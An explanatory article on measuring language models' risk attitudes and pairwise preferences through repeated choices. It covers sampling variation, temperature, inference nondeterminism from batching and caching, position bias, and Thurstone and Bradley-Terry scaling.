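# How stable AI models' answers are when preference and risk questions are repeated

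## Repeated questions, choices and risk attitudes: the basic terms

A large language model produces its answer piece by piece. At each step, the software draws the next piece at random from possibilities that the model has weighted, so the same question can get different answers. This makes it harder for researchers to learn what a model prefers or how much risk it accepts by asking it to make choices, because a single answer may be only one of several the model could have given.

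Suppose a model must choose between 9 tokens for sure and a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. (Tokens here are a made-up game currency, not the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) A researcher asks the question 50 times in the same words, and the model starts afresh each time. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) uses this gamble with sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens and repeats each choice 50 times.

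If the model chooses the sure 9 tokens all 50 times, it will very probably choose them on the next call too, though a model that chose them in only 94% of calls would still give 50 identical answers about one time in twenty. A split of 40 to 10 in favour of the sure amount suggests that the model tends to choose it but has no fixed answer. A researcher who had asked only once would have had about a one in five chance of recording the less common choice. If the split is 25 to 25, the model may be indifferent between the 9 tokens and the gamble, or its choice may have nothing to do with the payoffs. A researcher cannot tell which from 50 answers to this one question.

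### Trials, runs and choice probabilities

A *trial* is one call to a model with a given prompt (the text the researcher sends) and no memory of earlier calls. The case above has 50 trials. A *run* is one pass through a set of questions, with one trial per question. If the set has eleven questions, one for each sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, a run has eleven trials and 50 runs have 550. Repeating a trial shows how much a single answer varies, while repeating a run shows how much a score computed from many answers varies.

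The *choice probability* of an option is the share of trials in which the model would pick it if the same prompt were repeated without limit. Researchers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from a limited number of trials. If the model picks the option in 40 of 50 trials, the estimate is 80%, but another 50 trials might well give 37 or 43 picks. A choice probability applies to one model with one prompt and one group of settings, so researchers who change any of these must estimate a new one.

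Both options in the example appear in a *pairwise choice*, a question that forces the model to pick one of two options. Mikaelson and colleagues require the model to answer A or B in a fixed format. Because the model must return a letter, indifference can appear only in the pattern of answers over many trials. The format also allows *position bias*, a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label, regardless of its content.

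### One gamble, three attitudes to risk

The *expected value* of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and a 50% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. The *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as attractive as the gamble. Comparing the two shows the chooser's attitude to risk. A risk-averse chooser has a certainty equivalent below 10 and gives up some average payoff to avoid the gamble. A risk-neutral chooser's certainty equivalent is exactly 10. A risk-seeking chooser's is above 10, so they turn down some sure amounts larger than the gamble's average payoff.

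The table shows what three such choosers would do, if they always followed their certainty equivalents.

| Sure amount offered | Risk-averse (certainty equivalent 8) | Risk-neutral (10) | Risk-seeking (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | gamble | gamble | gamble |
| 9 tokens | sure amount | gamble | gamble |
| 11 tokens | sure amount | sure amount | gamble |
| 13 tokens | sure amount | sure amount | sure amount |

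The question with 9 tokens separates the risk-averse chooser from the other two, but the question with 11 tokens is needed to separate the risk-neutral chooser from the risk-seeking one. Researchers therefore use a *choice ladder*, a series of choices between one gamble and rising sure amounts. Economists who test people call this a multiple price list. In some earlier studies, people see the entire list and say where they would switch from the gamble to the sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues instead present each rung as a separate decision, with no hint that others exist, so that the range of amounts cannot serve as a reference point.

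When answers vary, the certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the model is as likely to choose as the gamble. In the opening case, a risk-neutral model would choose the gamble over 9 tokens every time, so even the 25 to 25 split suggests mild risk aversion if it reflects indifference.

Two models can share a certainty equivalent of 9 tokens, and so have the same measured attitude to risk, even though one model's answers vary far more than the other's. The more consistent model might always choose the gamble over a sure 8 tokens and always choose a sure 10 tokens over the gamble. The other might choose the sure amount in 35% of trials when it is 8 tokens, 50% when it is 9 and 65% when it is 10.

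None of these labels explains why the chooser chooses as it does. As Mikaelson and colleagues point out, a person may take a small certain sum because she dislikes the risk or because she has little use for a larger sum. Economic models often combine the two reasons into one number, and this kind of ladder does not separate them.

### Three kinds of stability

People who ask whether a model's risk attitude is "stable" may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

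*Sampling variation* means differences between answers to an identical prompt under identical settings. One setting is the *temperature*, which makes the probabilities the software uses to draw the next piece of text more even or more concentrated. The 40 to 10 split is entirely sampling variation, because the researcher changed nothing between the calls.

*Wording variation* means differences between answers to prompts that present the same choice in different words, order or format. Mikaelson and colleagues, for instance, replace "50% chance of receiving 20 Tokens" with "5 in 10 times you receive 20 Tokens", put the options in a table or name the gamble first. Whether two prompts present the same choice is partly a matter of judgement. Mikaelson and colleagues also add sentences that they think should not change a genuine preference, such as a statement that the tokens matter a great deal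 and that this is the round that counts. A person might reasonably take such a statement as a new reason for caution.

Mikaelson and colleagues use "consistency" to describe whether a model's risk attitude carries over to other kinds of decision, and "stability" to describe whether it holds under smaller changes. For example, a researcher who has measured a model's choices over 20 tokens may want to know how it chooses with ten million dollars, on behalf of a user, or about medical treatment. A difference between these settings isn't necessarily a fault. A sensible adviser could accept a gamble over ten dollars but refuse a scaled-up version of it with somebody's retirement savings. When attitudes differ in this way, though, a test with small stakes is little help in predicting decisions with large ones.

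### The comparison with psychological tests

Psychologists treat the variation between repetitions and between wordings as a matter of reliability. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. They stress that no definition of a replication is correct for every purpose, so the investigator has to decide which conditions may change from one replication to the next. Any condition that may change counts as a source of error, and the "true score" is the average over all the replications that the definition allows.

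Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated administrations of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different versions meant to measure the same thing. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, and Mikaelson and colleagues apply both ideas to language models. Repeated trials of one prompt correspond to a retest, and trials of equivalent prompts correspond to parallel forms. A choice probability is a true score for replications that keep the wording fixed. If the wording may also change, the true score becomes an average over wordings, which can be quite different.

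Reporting one kind of consistency as another misleads readers. Lee and Harris give the example of an investigator who wants to know whether applicants to a degree programme would keep their rank order if they answered different questions on another day, but who estimates reliability from a single sitting. That estimate leaves out the day as a source of error, so it is likely to be too high. Similarly, an evaluator who sends one prompt 50 times and then calls the measured risk attitude reliable has left out wording as a source of error.

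The analogy with people fails because a person who meets a question again may remember the earlier answer and repeat it. People also learn, get tired and grow familiar with the procedure, so their repeated answers are not independent. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) describes how test theory avoids this problem. In 1968 the psychometricians Lord and Novick, who took the idea from Lazarsfeld, imagined an interviewer who asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, erases the effects of having asked him, and asks again, many times over. The proportion of favourable answers estimates Mr. Brown's probability of giving one.

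Asking the same question repeatedly, with no memory of earlier answers, is only a thought experiment with a person but close to ordinary laboratory practice with a language model, because a fresh call contains no trace of the others. Researchers do have to make sure the calls are separate. Lin recommends separate sessions through a provider's programming interface, since chat websites may have memory features that carry material over, and warns that some research software stores replies and returns an old one instead of a new one. If the calls are separate, researchers can directly measure how much one model's answers vary. Test developers can rarely do this for one person, and usually have to infer the error from the scores of many people.

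The lack of memory also changes what a retest measures. Psychologists who repeat a personality test after a month usually want to know whether a trait has lasted, because people may change in that time. A model changes only if its provider alters it or the systems that run it. For an unaltered model, 50 trials within a minute and 50 trials spread over a month estimate the same quantity, the randomness in the model's output for a given input. Lin calls this response variance. Close agreement between trials is therefore not evidence of a trait that lasts over time. If the provider updates the model without notice, answers from different dates may come from what are in effect different models, which Lin lists as a source of error in a retest.

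### Stable answers, varying answers and preferences

If a model always answers "A", whatever option A is, repeating a prompt 50 times produces 50 identical answers. Its choice probability is 100%, but it has shown no preference about tokens. Swapping the options would expose this habit, while repeating the same prompt more times would not. Such systematic influences need not lower reliability, but Lee and Harris treat them as threats to validity, that is, to whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

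Stable answers are harder to interpret when they come from calculation. A model may work out that the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, compare 10 with 9 and take the gamble every time. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that this stability may come from the procedure rather than from a deep attitude to risk, because a calculation gives the same result however someone phrases the question. Always following the expected value still counts as risk neutrality on the definition above. Someone who wants to predict further choices between stated numbers can ignore the reason behind the answers. Predicting what the model will do when nobody has supplied the odds takes more care, because the model may be unable to calculate and may rely on some other consideration instead.

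Answers can vary even when the preference behind them is real. Mr. Brown's answers change because he is not certain how he feels about the United Nations, but it would be odd to conclude that he has no attitude to it. If he gives a favourable answer in 80% of the imagined interviews, that proportion may be quite stable. Mikaelson and colleagues note that economists commonly describe human choice under risk in a similar way, with some randomness around a single switching point.

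A chooser whose certainty equivalent is 9 tokens should split about 25 to 25 between the gamble and a sure 9 tokens. The other rungs of the ladder help show whether this explains a model's even split. If the model takes the gamble in nearly every trial against 5 tokens and the sure amount in nearly every trial against 15, its choices follow the payoffs and the even split marks its point of indifference. If it splits evenly at 5, 9 and 15 tokens, the size of the sure amount makes no difference to its choices, and the ladder gives no certainty equivalent.

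## Why an identical question can get a different answer

Suppose a prompt offers option A, the gamble on 20 game tokens, and option B, the sure 9, and tells the model to reply with one letter. The software first splits the prompt into pieces called text tokens. The model then scores every text token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in *The Token Not Taken* that this step is a fixed calculation. The same text, model and order of arithmetic give the same scores every time. Chance normally enters only afterwards, when the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one text token.

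### From scores to a drawn answer

The *softmax* function turns scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature below 1 stretches the differences between scores and a temperature above 1 shrinks them.

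To draw a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

If only the letters A and B have any real chance, the formula depends on nothing but the gap d between their scores:

p(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d / T))

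If the logit for A, the gamble, is 1 higher than the logit for the other option, p(A) at a temperature of 1 is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.368), or 0.73. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gap, so p(A) rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.135), or 0.88. If two researchers each ran the same prompt 100 times on the same model, one at each temperature, they could therefore expect about 73 and 88 gambles.

| Gap between the two scores | Favoured answer, temperature 1 | Two trials disagree | Favoured answer, temperature 0.5 | Two trials disagree |
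|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 88% | 21% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 98% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% | 99.97% | 0.07% |

If a model chooses A over B with probability p, the chance that two trials disagree is 2p(1−p). This is largest when p is ½, because p(1−p) equals ¼ − (p − ½)². The factor p(1−p) is also the variance of a single answer, if A counts as 1 and B as 0. Answers therefore vary most on questions where the model is close to indifferent, which on a choice ladder are the rungs near the certainty equivalent.

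Temperature can't change which letter has the higher score, and two letters with equal scores are equally likely at every temperature. So when the answer is a single letter, temperature changes how sharply a model's choices switch along the ladder, but not where they switch.

Many services also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-p sampling*, for example, keeps the most probable tokens, starting with the likeliest, until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If the total is 0.9 and answer A has a probability of 0.95, only A is kept. The model then answers A in every trial, so the tester sees perfect consistency even though the other answer had a 5% chance before the cut.

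### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some providers hide that text from the user. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a reasoning trace is itself a sequence of drawn tokens. A different token near the start can lead to different reasoning and a different conclusion, so the software in effect draws an entire path. The choice probability is an average over all the paths the model might take:

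P(gamble) = Σ P(path) × P(gamble, given that path)

Suppose that in 70% of reasoning paths the model works out that the gamble is worth 10 game tokens on average and decides to take it. In the other 30% it focuses on the chance of getting nothing and decides on the sure 9. Once the model has written its conclusion, it almost always gives the matching letter, so suppose that letter has a probability of 0.99. The model then chooses the gamble with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or just under 0.70. In this example, about 95% of the variance in the answers comes from differences between paths, and the rest comes from the draw of the letter.

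This matters to researchers who measure a preference by the probability of the answer token instead of by counting answers. If a model answers directly, that probability is the choice probability, so one call is enough. If a model reasons first, it is only the probability of the letter after one particular reasoning path. In the example, a researcher would read either 99% for the gamble or 99% for the sure amount, when the correct figure is 70% for the gamble. Averaging the readings over many paths does give 70%, but it saves only about 5% of the calls needed to get the same precision by counting letters. Telling the model to answer immediately makes a single reading usable again, but it measures how the model chooses without reasoning, which may not be how it chooses in use.

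The simple rule about temperature also fails when a model reasons before answering. Suppose a model can open its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first always leads to the gamble and the other two always lead to the sure amount. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses the sure amount in 60% of trials. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always takes the first opening and chooses the gamble. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to evaluations at temperature zero on similar grounds, because one fixed answer per prompt hides the rest of the distribution. The objection is strong for preference tests, because a temperature of zero would turn the 73% in the first example into 100% and would reverse the majority in this one.

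### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

The softmax formula is undefined at a temperature of T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software usually handles this setting by choosing the highest-scoring token, so there is no random sampling and every trial should give the same text.

In practice, setting a model's temperature to zero often doesn't make its answers identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab describe sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave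 it as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model's scores come from a huge number of such additions.

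Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of additions would change between two identical calls. Horace He and his colleagues multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. They argue that the operations a model uses to produce text behave the same way. They therefore think the common explanation misses the main cause. That explanation is that a graphics processor does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish.

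Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to changes in batch size. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. With many requests, each processor core can work through a sum on its own. With few requests, some cores would stand idle, so the software may split a sum between cores and then add the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and hence the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab calls a calculation *batch-invariant* if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others share the batch. Most model-serving software lacks this property. Even if the server always produces the same outputs from the same set of requests, a user can't predict its output without knowing how many other people are using it.

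A tiny change in the scores matters only if two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499, where a rounding difference can reverse the order. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how close the scores have to be. They ran identical text through a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first alone and then in batches of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. In all 62 cases, the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart. In a choice between two letters at a temperature of 1, a gap that small means the probabilities are no further apart than about 51% and 49%. Nothing changed when the researchers ran the text alone a second time.

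Batching should therefore rarely change a one-letter answer unless the model is almost exactly indifferent. Longer answers offer many more chances for a near-tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also compared 256 answers to school mathematics problems from a fine-tuned version of the model. Although the answers averaged only about 120 tokens, 53.8% differed somewhere between the single and batched conditions. The effect depends on the length of the text, so a quick check can easily miss it. In one of their tests, batching altered the gap between the top scores at more than half of the positions in sequences of 256 tokens and at none in sequences of 512.

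Rounding also affects tests at ordinary temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, recorded token probabilities over 50 runs on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, with other questions in the same batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, even though the scores fluctuated by similar amounts at all probability levels. This happens because softmax turns a small change in the gap d into a change in p(A) that is p(1−p)/T times as large. Probabilities are therefore most sensitive to rounding near indifference, where the same factor also makes answers vary most.

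Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding probably has a non-negligible effect on text generated at temperatures above zero. The effect on counts of choices is smaller. Suppose the probability of choosing the gamble varies between 0.48 and 0.52 as batches change. If each trial runs in a different batch, the answers still split evenly and vary no more than they would at a constant 0.50. The estimate is off, by about two percentage points, only if conditions stay the same throughout a run, for instance because a tester sends every trial on a night with little traffic.

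### When the server reuses earlier work

*Prefix caching* may also change the answer to a repeated question. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, most servers reuse the stored intermediate results for that text. The server still generates a new answer, unlike the research software that returns an old reply, but the reused results may have been calculated by adding numbers in a different order than a fresh calculation would.

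*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by using temperature zero, a fixed seed and one request at a time, which rules out sampling and other users' requests as causes. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched in all ten configurations, down to the reported probability of every token. With it on, the 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B wrote different text for 2 of 100 mathematics problems depending on whether it used stored or fresh results. A version compressed to about four bits per number to save memory did so for 43 of 100. Each version gave the same text every time when it used only stored results or only fresh ones.

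When a tester sends one prompt 50 times, the server may calculate the first answer from scratch and the other 49 from stored results. At temperature zero, those 49 may be a single calculation repeated, so their agreement is weak evidence of how firm the preference is.

Tokens again change at near-ties, but the limit of 0.05 from the very small model doesn't apply here. In the four-bit version, tokens changed at 20 of 246 positions where the gap was between 0.3 and 1, and at 4 of 629 where it was between 1 and 3. None changed at the 8,038 positions with a wider gap.

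A model run on one's own computer can also give different answers to the same question. The popular program llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, 31 of 80 multi-step tasks took a different course when a compressed model repeated them with this cache on, compared with 1 of 80 with it off. The result also depended on what the server had processed before, so the order of the questions in a run can affect the answers.

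Different text often leads to the same answer, however. In a test with 500 mathematics problems, the stored and fresh routes produced different text for about 45% of them, but only 12 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Answers to preference questions may change more often. Most lines of reasoning about a mathematics problem lead to the one correct answer, but a model that is nearly indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount has no correct answer to reach, so different reasoning can more easily lead to a different choice.

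### Remedies and their costs

Testers who control the server can remove most of the numerical variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman replies were then identical. The new operations are slower: a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how its developers built on this work for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

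More precise arithmetic also helps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens at 32,640 positions when their small model used 32-bit numbers, which take roughly twice the memory and computation of the usual 16-bit formats. Other systems recalculate only the near-ties. MarginGate, described in the same paper, rechecks about 19% of the steps on an eight-billion-parameter model.

Their own proposal is to train the model to widen the gap between its two best tokens. This cut the share of mathematics answers that depended on batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. It doesn't help someone who wants to measure preferences, because the training changes the gap between the two best answers, which is what they want to measure.

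Switching off prefix caching adds a lot of computation in long tasks, where the model has to process the same conversation again at every step. It adds little for a question about a gamble, which is only a few lines long.

Fixing the seed, the starting value for the random draws, can also make sampled answers repeatable. The software generates its random numbers by a fixed rule, so the same seed and the same scores produce the same draws. This is useful for checking someone else's results, but it can distort an estimate of a choice probability because fifty calls with one seed can amount to a single trial. Each call used for the estimate therefore needs its own seed.

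Joshi and colleagues argue against deterministic inference as a general goal because it suppresses the variety in a model's answers. This is a fair criticism of temperature zero, but it applies much less to batch-invariant arithmetic. A tester can use such arithmetic to remove rounding differences, keep the temperature at 1 and give each trial a different seed, and the answers will still vary as the model's probabilities imply. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish identical output from distributional reproducibility, which means that the frequencies of different answers stay the same. Measuring a choice probability requires only distributional reproducibility.

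### What testers cannot see on commercial services

On a commercial service, the provider controls batching, caching and arithmetic. Some providers don't return token probabilities, or return them for only a few of the most likely tokens, so testers have to estimate choice probabilities by counting answers.

Some companies also fix the temperature, particularly for reasoning models, which makes models harder to compare. A model that answers directly and takes the gamble in 73% of trials could have a score gap of 1 at a temperature of 1, or a gap of 0.5 at a temperature of 0.5. If one company's model gives steadier answers than another's, it may be because its temperature is lower, not because its preference is firmer. The choice frequencies still describe how each service behaves as sold, which is enough for many purposes.

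Testers also cannot control unannounced model updates, which Joshi and colleagues list among the reasons identical requests get different answers. They note that OpenAI warned of small differences over time, promised only "mostly consistent" output even with a fixed seed, and introduced a "system fingerprint" to help users notice when the underlying system changes.

Model updates cause *drift*, a change in the choice probability itself. Running more trials reduces the effect of sampling variation on an estimate, but it does not remove the effect of drift. If a provider changes the model halfway through a study, the pooled results combine answers from two different models.

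Suppose a model takes the gamble in 40 of 50 trials one week and in 36 of 50 a month later. Sampling variation alone would often produce a difference this large. But if the choice probability had not changed, a gap as large as the one between 40 and 28 would appear only about once in a hundred such comparisons. Testers can check for drift by sending the same small set of prompts at the start, middle and end of a study and comparing how often the model gives each answer. If they find a shift too large for chance, something on the provider's side has probably changed, but they can't tell from this test whether it was the model, the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt or the sampling settings.

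## How often pairwise preferences change on repetition

At a temperature of zero, models rarely change their choice between two options. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred, told them to reply only with A or B, and repeated each pair ten times. Depending on the model, an average of 95.9% to 100% of the answers to a pair matched the model's more common answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-Plus and Qwen2.5-Turbo never changed an answer in 400 calls each. The other models changed their answers mostly on pairs where critics had acclaimed both films and the model's overall scores for them were close.

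Choices vary more at a temperature of 1, which *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used for most of its experiments. The researchers collected 20 answers per pair, swapping the order of the options for half of them, and GPT-4o gave its more common choice in 90.3% of answers on average. This figure therefore reflects any effect of option order as well as sampling variation. The two studies also used different models and options, so temperature may not explain the whole difference.

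Neither figure shows what a model prefers overall. For that, researchers have to combine the answers to many pairs into a single scale.

### From choice shares to a preference scale

The *Thurstone model*, which dates from 1927, treats the utility of an option (a number for how attractive it is) as a random draw. Each time the chooser faces two options, each option gets a new draw from its own bell curve, and the choice goes to the higher draw. Suppose option x has an average utility of μₓ and a standard deviation of σₓ, and option y has μᵧ and σᵧ. If the draws are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with an average of μₓ − μᵧ and a variance of σₓ² + σᵧ². The chooser picks x whenever this difference is positive, so

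P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The *Bradley-Terry model*, from 1952, gives each option a positive strength π and makes the choice probability the option's share of the two strengths:

P(x over y) = πₓ ÷ (πₓ + πᵧ) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θₓ − θᵧ)))

Here θ, the logarithm of π, is the utility. The second form is the softmax formula for two letters, where the utility gap replaces the score gap divided by the temperature.

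Suppose an AI model chooses the gamble over a sure amount in 16 of 20 trials, or 80%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the utility gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = ln 4, or 1.39. In the Thurstone model, if both options have a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 0.84 × √2, or 1.19, because Φ(0.84) is 0.80. The two numbers differ only because the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models use different units. In both, the unit depends on how random the choices are, and the zero point is arbitrary.

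This makes it risky to compare utility gaps between models, since a lower temperature can widen them just as a firmer preference can.

A scale also predicts untested choices. If an AI model chooses A over B in 80% of trials and B over C in 80%, the Bradley-Terry gap between A and C should be 2.77, so the AI model should choose A over C in 94% of trials. The Thurstone model with equal standard deviations predicts 95%. If the AI model instead chose C over A most of the time, its choices would form a cycle, and no placement of the three options on one scale could reproduce them. Researchers use such predictions to test whether a model's choices fit a single set of preferences.

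A small difference in counts changes the estimated Bradley-Terry gap most when a choice is nearly unanimous. Going from 16 to 17 out of 20 raises the gap from 1.39 to 1.73, but going from 19 to 20 raises it from 2.94 to infinity. The standard error of the gap is roughly 1 ÷ √(np(1−p)), where n is the number of trials and p is the choice probability. For 20 trials, this is 0.45 at a probability of 50% and 1.03 at 95%. The estimated gap is therefore least certain near unanimity, even though answers vary most near indifference. Comparisons with other options help make the estimate more precise. Jee and Shaw also add a small number of fictional wins to each film's record, so that an unbeaten film doesn't receive infinite strength.

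### Measuring decisiveness

Mazeika and colleagues applied the Thurstone model to 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Testing all 124,750 possible pairs 20 times each would have taken about 2.5 million calls per model. They instead used 8,965 pairs and chose most of them as they went along, favouring outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons and pairs whose estimated utilities were close. For each pair, they collected ten answers with one outcome first and ten with the other first. They then fitted an average and a variance for every outcome, 1,000 numbers in all, and checked the fit on pairs they had left out.

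The fitted utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's more common choice in 92.0% of these unseen pairs, compared with 50.3% when the researchers replaced the model with a random choice between A and B. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. These results are strong evidence that the choices contain an ordering, because random answers to thousands of pairs would almost never fit a scale this well.

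They also report *average confidence*, the share of answers that went to the more common choice, averaged over all pairs. They interpret a higher value as greater decisiveness. Average confidence was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random chooser.

The random chooser scores above 50% because the more common of two answers always makes up at least half of the total. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the side that comes up more often takes 58.8% of the tosses on average, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. With two tosses, the average would be 75%. Average confidence therefore depends on the number of repetitions, and a model looks more decisive than it is when there are few of them. Comparing two such figures requires knowing how many answers each is based on.

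For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted averages at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. Temperature therefore barely changed the pattern of preferences, but the gaps between the averages could still have changed in size, because a correlation stays the same if every gap doubles. For GPT-4o, the number of repetitions made more difference than the temperature.

### Position bias and swapped options

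A model that always answers "A" chooses the gamble in all 20 trials if the gamble always comes first. If the researcher puts the sure amount first in half of the trials, the model chooses the gamble in 10 of the 20, or 50%, even though its answer to each prompt never changes.

The table shows how different patterns can produce the same combined share.

| Gamble chosen when it is option A | Gamble chosen when it is option B | Combined share | What the pattern suggests |
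|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | A steady choice of the gamble |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | A steady choice of the letter A |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | Sampling variation without position bias |
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | A preference with sampling variation |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% | A preference with some position bias |

Researchers who keep the two orders separate can measure how much each source contributes. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing the gamble in the two orders and p is their average, then

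p(1−p) = ½[p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] + ((p₁−p₂) ÷ 2)²

The first term on the right is sampling variation and the second is the effect of order. For the model that always answers "A", the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. In the last row of the table, the terms are 0.12 and 0.04. Average confidence combines the two, so we can't tell from GPT-4o's score of 90.3% how often it would change its answer to an identical prompt.

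If the order of the options decides the answer to many pairs, some of the apparent weak preferences in *Utility Engineering* may come only from averaging two opposite answers, and the model may have no view about the options. Mazeika and colleagues themselves found such order effects in leading models of the time. In pairs with a confidence below 70%, GPT-4o often favoured the letter A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B.

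They reply that a model forced to choose between two options it likes equally may always give the same letter, so averaging the two orders correctly records indifference. In their main example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car and answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, its choice followed the options instead of the letter. They also found that averaging over both orders made fitted utilities much better at predicting unseen choices across a wide range of models.

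The better predictions are weak evidence for this reply. Averaging the two orders cancels a preference for one letter, so it would improve predictions just as much if that preference were a meaningless habit. The car example is more convincing, because a model that ignored the options would not have reacted to the amount. But the example also shows that the measurement can be coarse. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $4,000, the method would record it as indifferent between the car and either $3,000 or $4,000, although it would presumably take $4,000 over $3,000. No single utility for the car could match all of these choices.

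Averaging can also make a real preference look weaker than it is. Suppose the gamble has a utility advantage of 1 over the sure amount, and whichever option has the letter A gets a bonus of 3. The gamble's advantage is 1 + 3 = 4 when it has the letter A and 1 − 3 = −2 when the sure amount does, so in the Bradley-Terry model it wins 98% and 12% of trials. The average is 55%, which corresponds to a utility gap of only 0.2. Without the letter effect, the gamble would have won 73% of trials.

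### Reading choice probabilities directly

In this example, a researcher who could see the probabilities of the two letters could recover the true gap from two calls, one in each order. The log odds of the gamble are 4 in the first order and −2 in the second, so the gap is their average, 1. Counting answers works less well, because ten answers in the first order would probably all favour the gamble, and the log odds of ten out of ten are infinite.

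Comparing token probabilities in this way works only if the two possible answers start with different tokens. The researcher also has to check the two letters' combined probability. If it is only 30% because the model usually starts with a refusal or an explanation, the ratio of the letters' probabilities describes only the minority of responses that start with one of the letters.

The method can't be used when a provider withholds the probabilities, though researchers who run an open model themselves can always read them. It also loses its advantage when a model reasons before it answers, for the reason given in the previous section. Mazeika and colleagues trained one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that the probabilities of its two answer letters matched the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly.

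Researchers can also ask a model to state the probabilities in words. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, did this because they considered both token probabilities and repeated choices impractical at their study's scale. They described a traveller and a departure airport, listed 300 American airports and asked the model how likely the traveller was to choose each one. They repeated each prompt up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. They tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and checked their findings on choices of restaurants and consumer products.

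The most likely destinations settled quickly, while the unlikely ones kept changing. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, the first answer from Llama-3.3-70B gave some probability to 19 airports. After 20 answers the total was 32, but few new airports appeared after the third answer. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 29 airports to 100 and took 17 answers to level off. The answers settled partly because the researchers pooled them cumulatively, so each new answer had less influence on the total.

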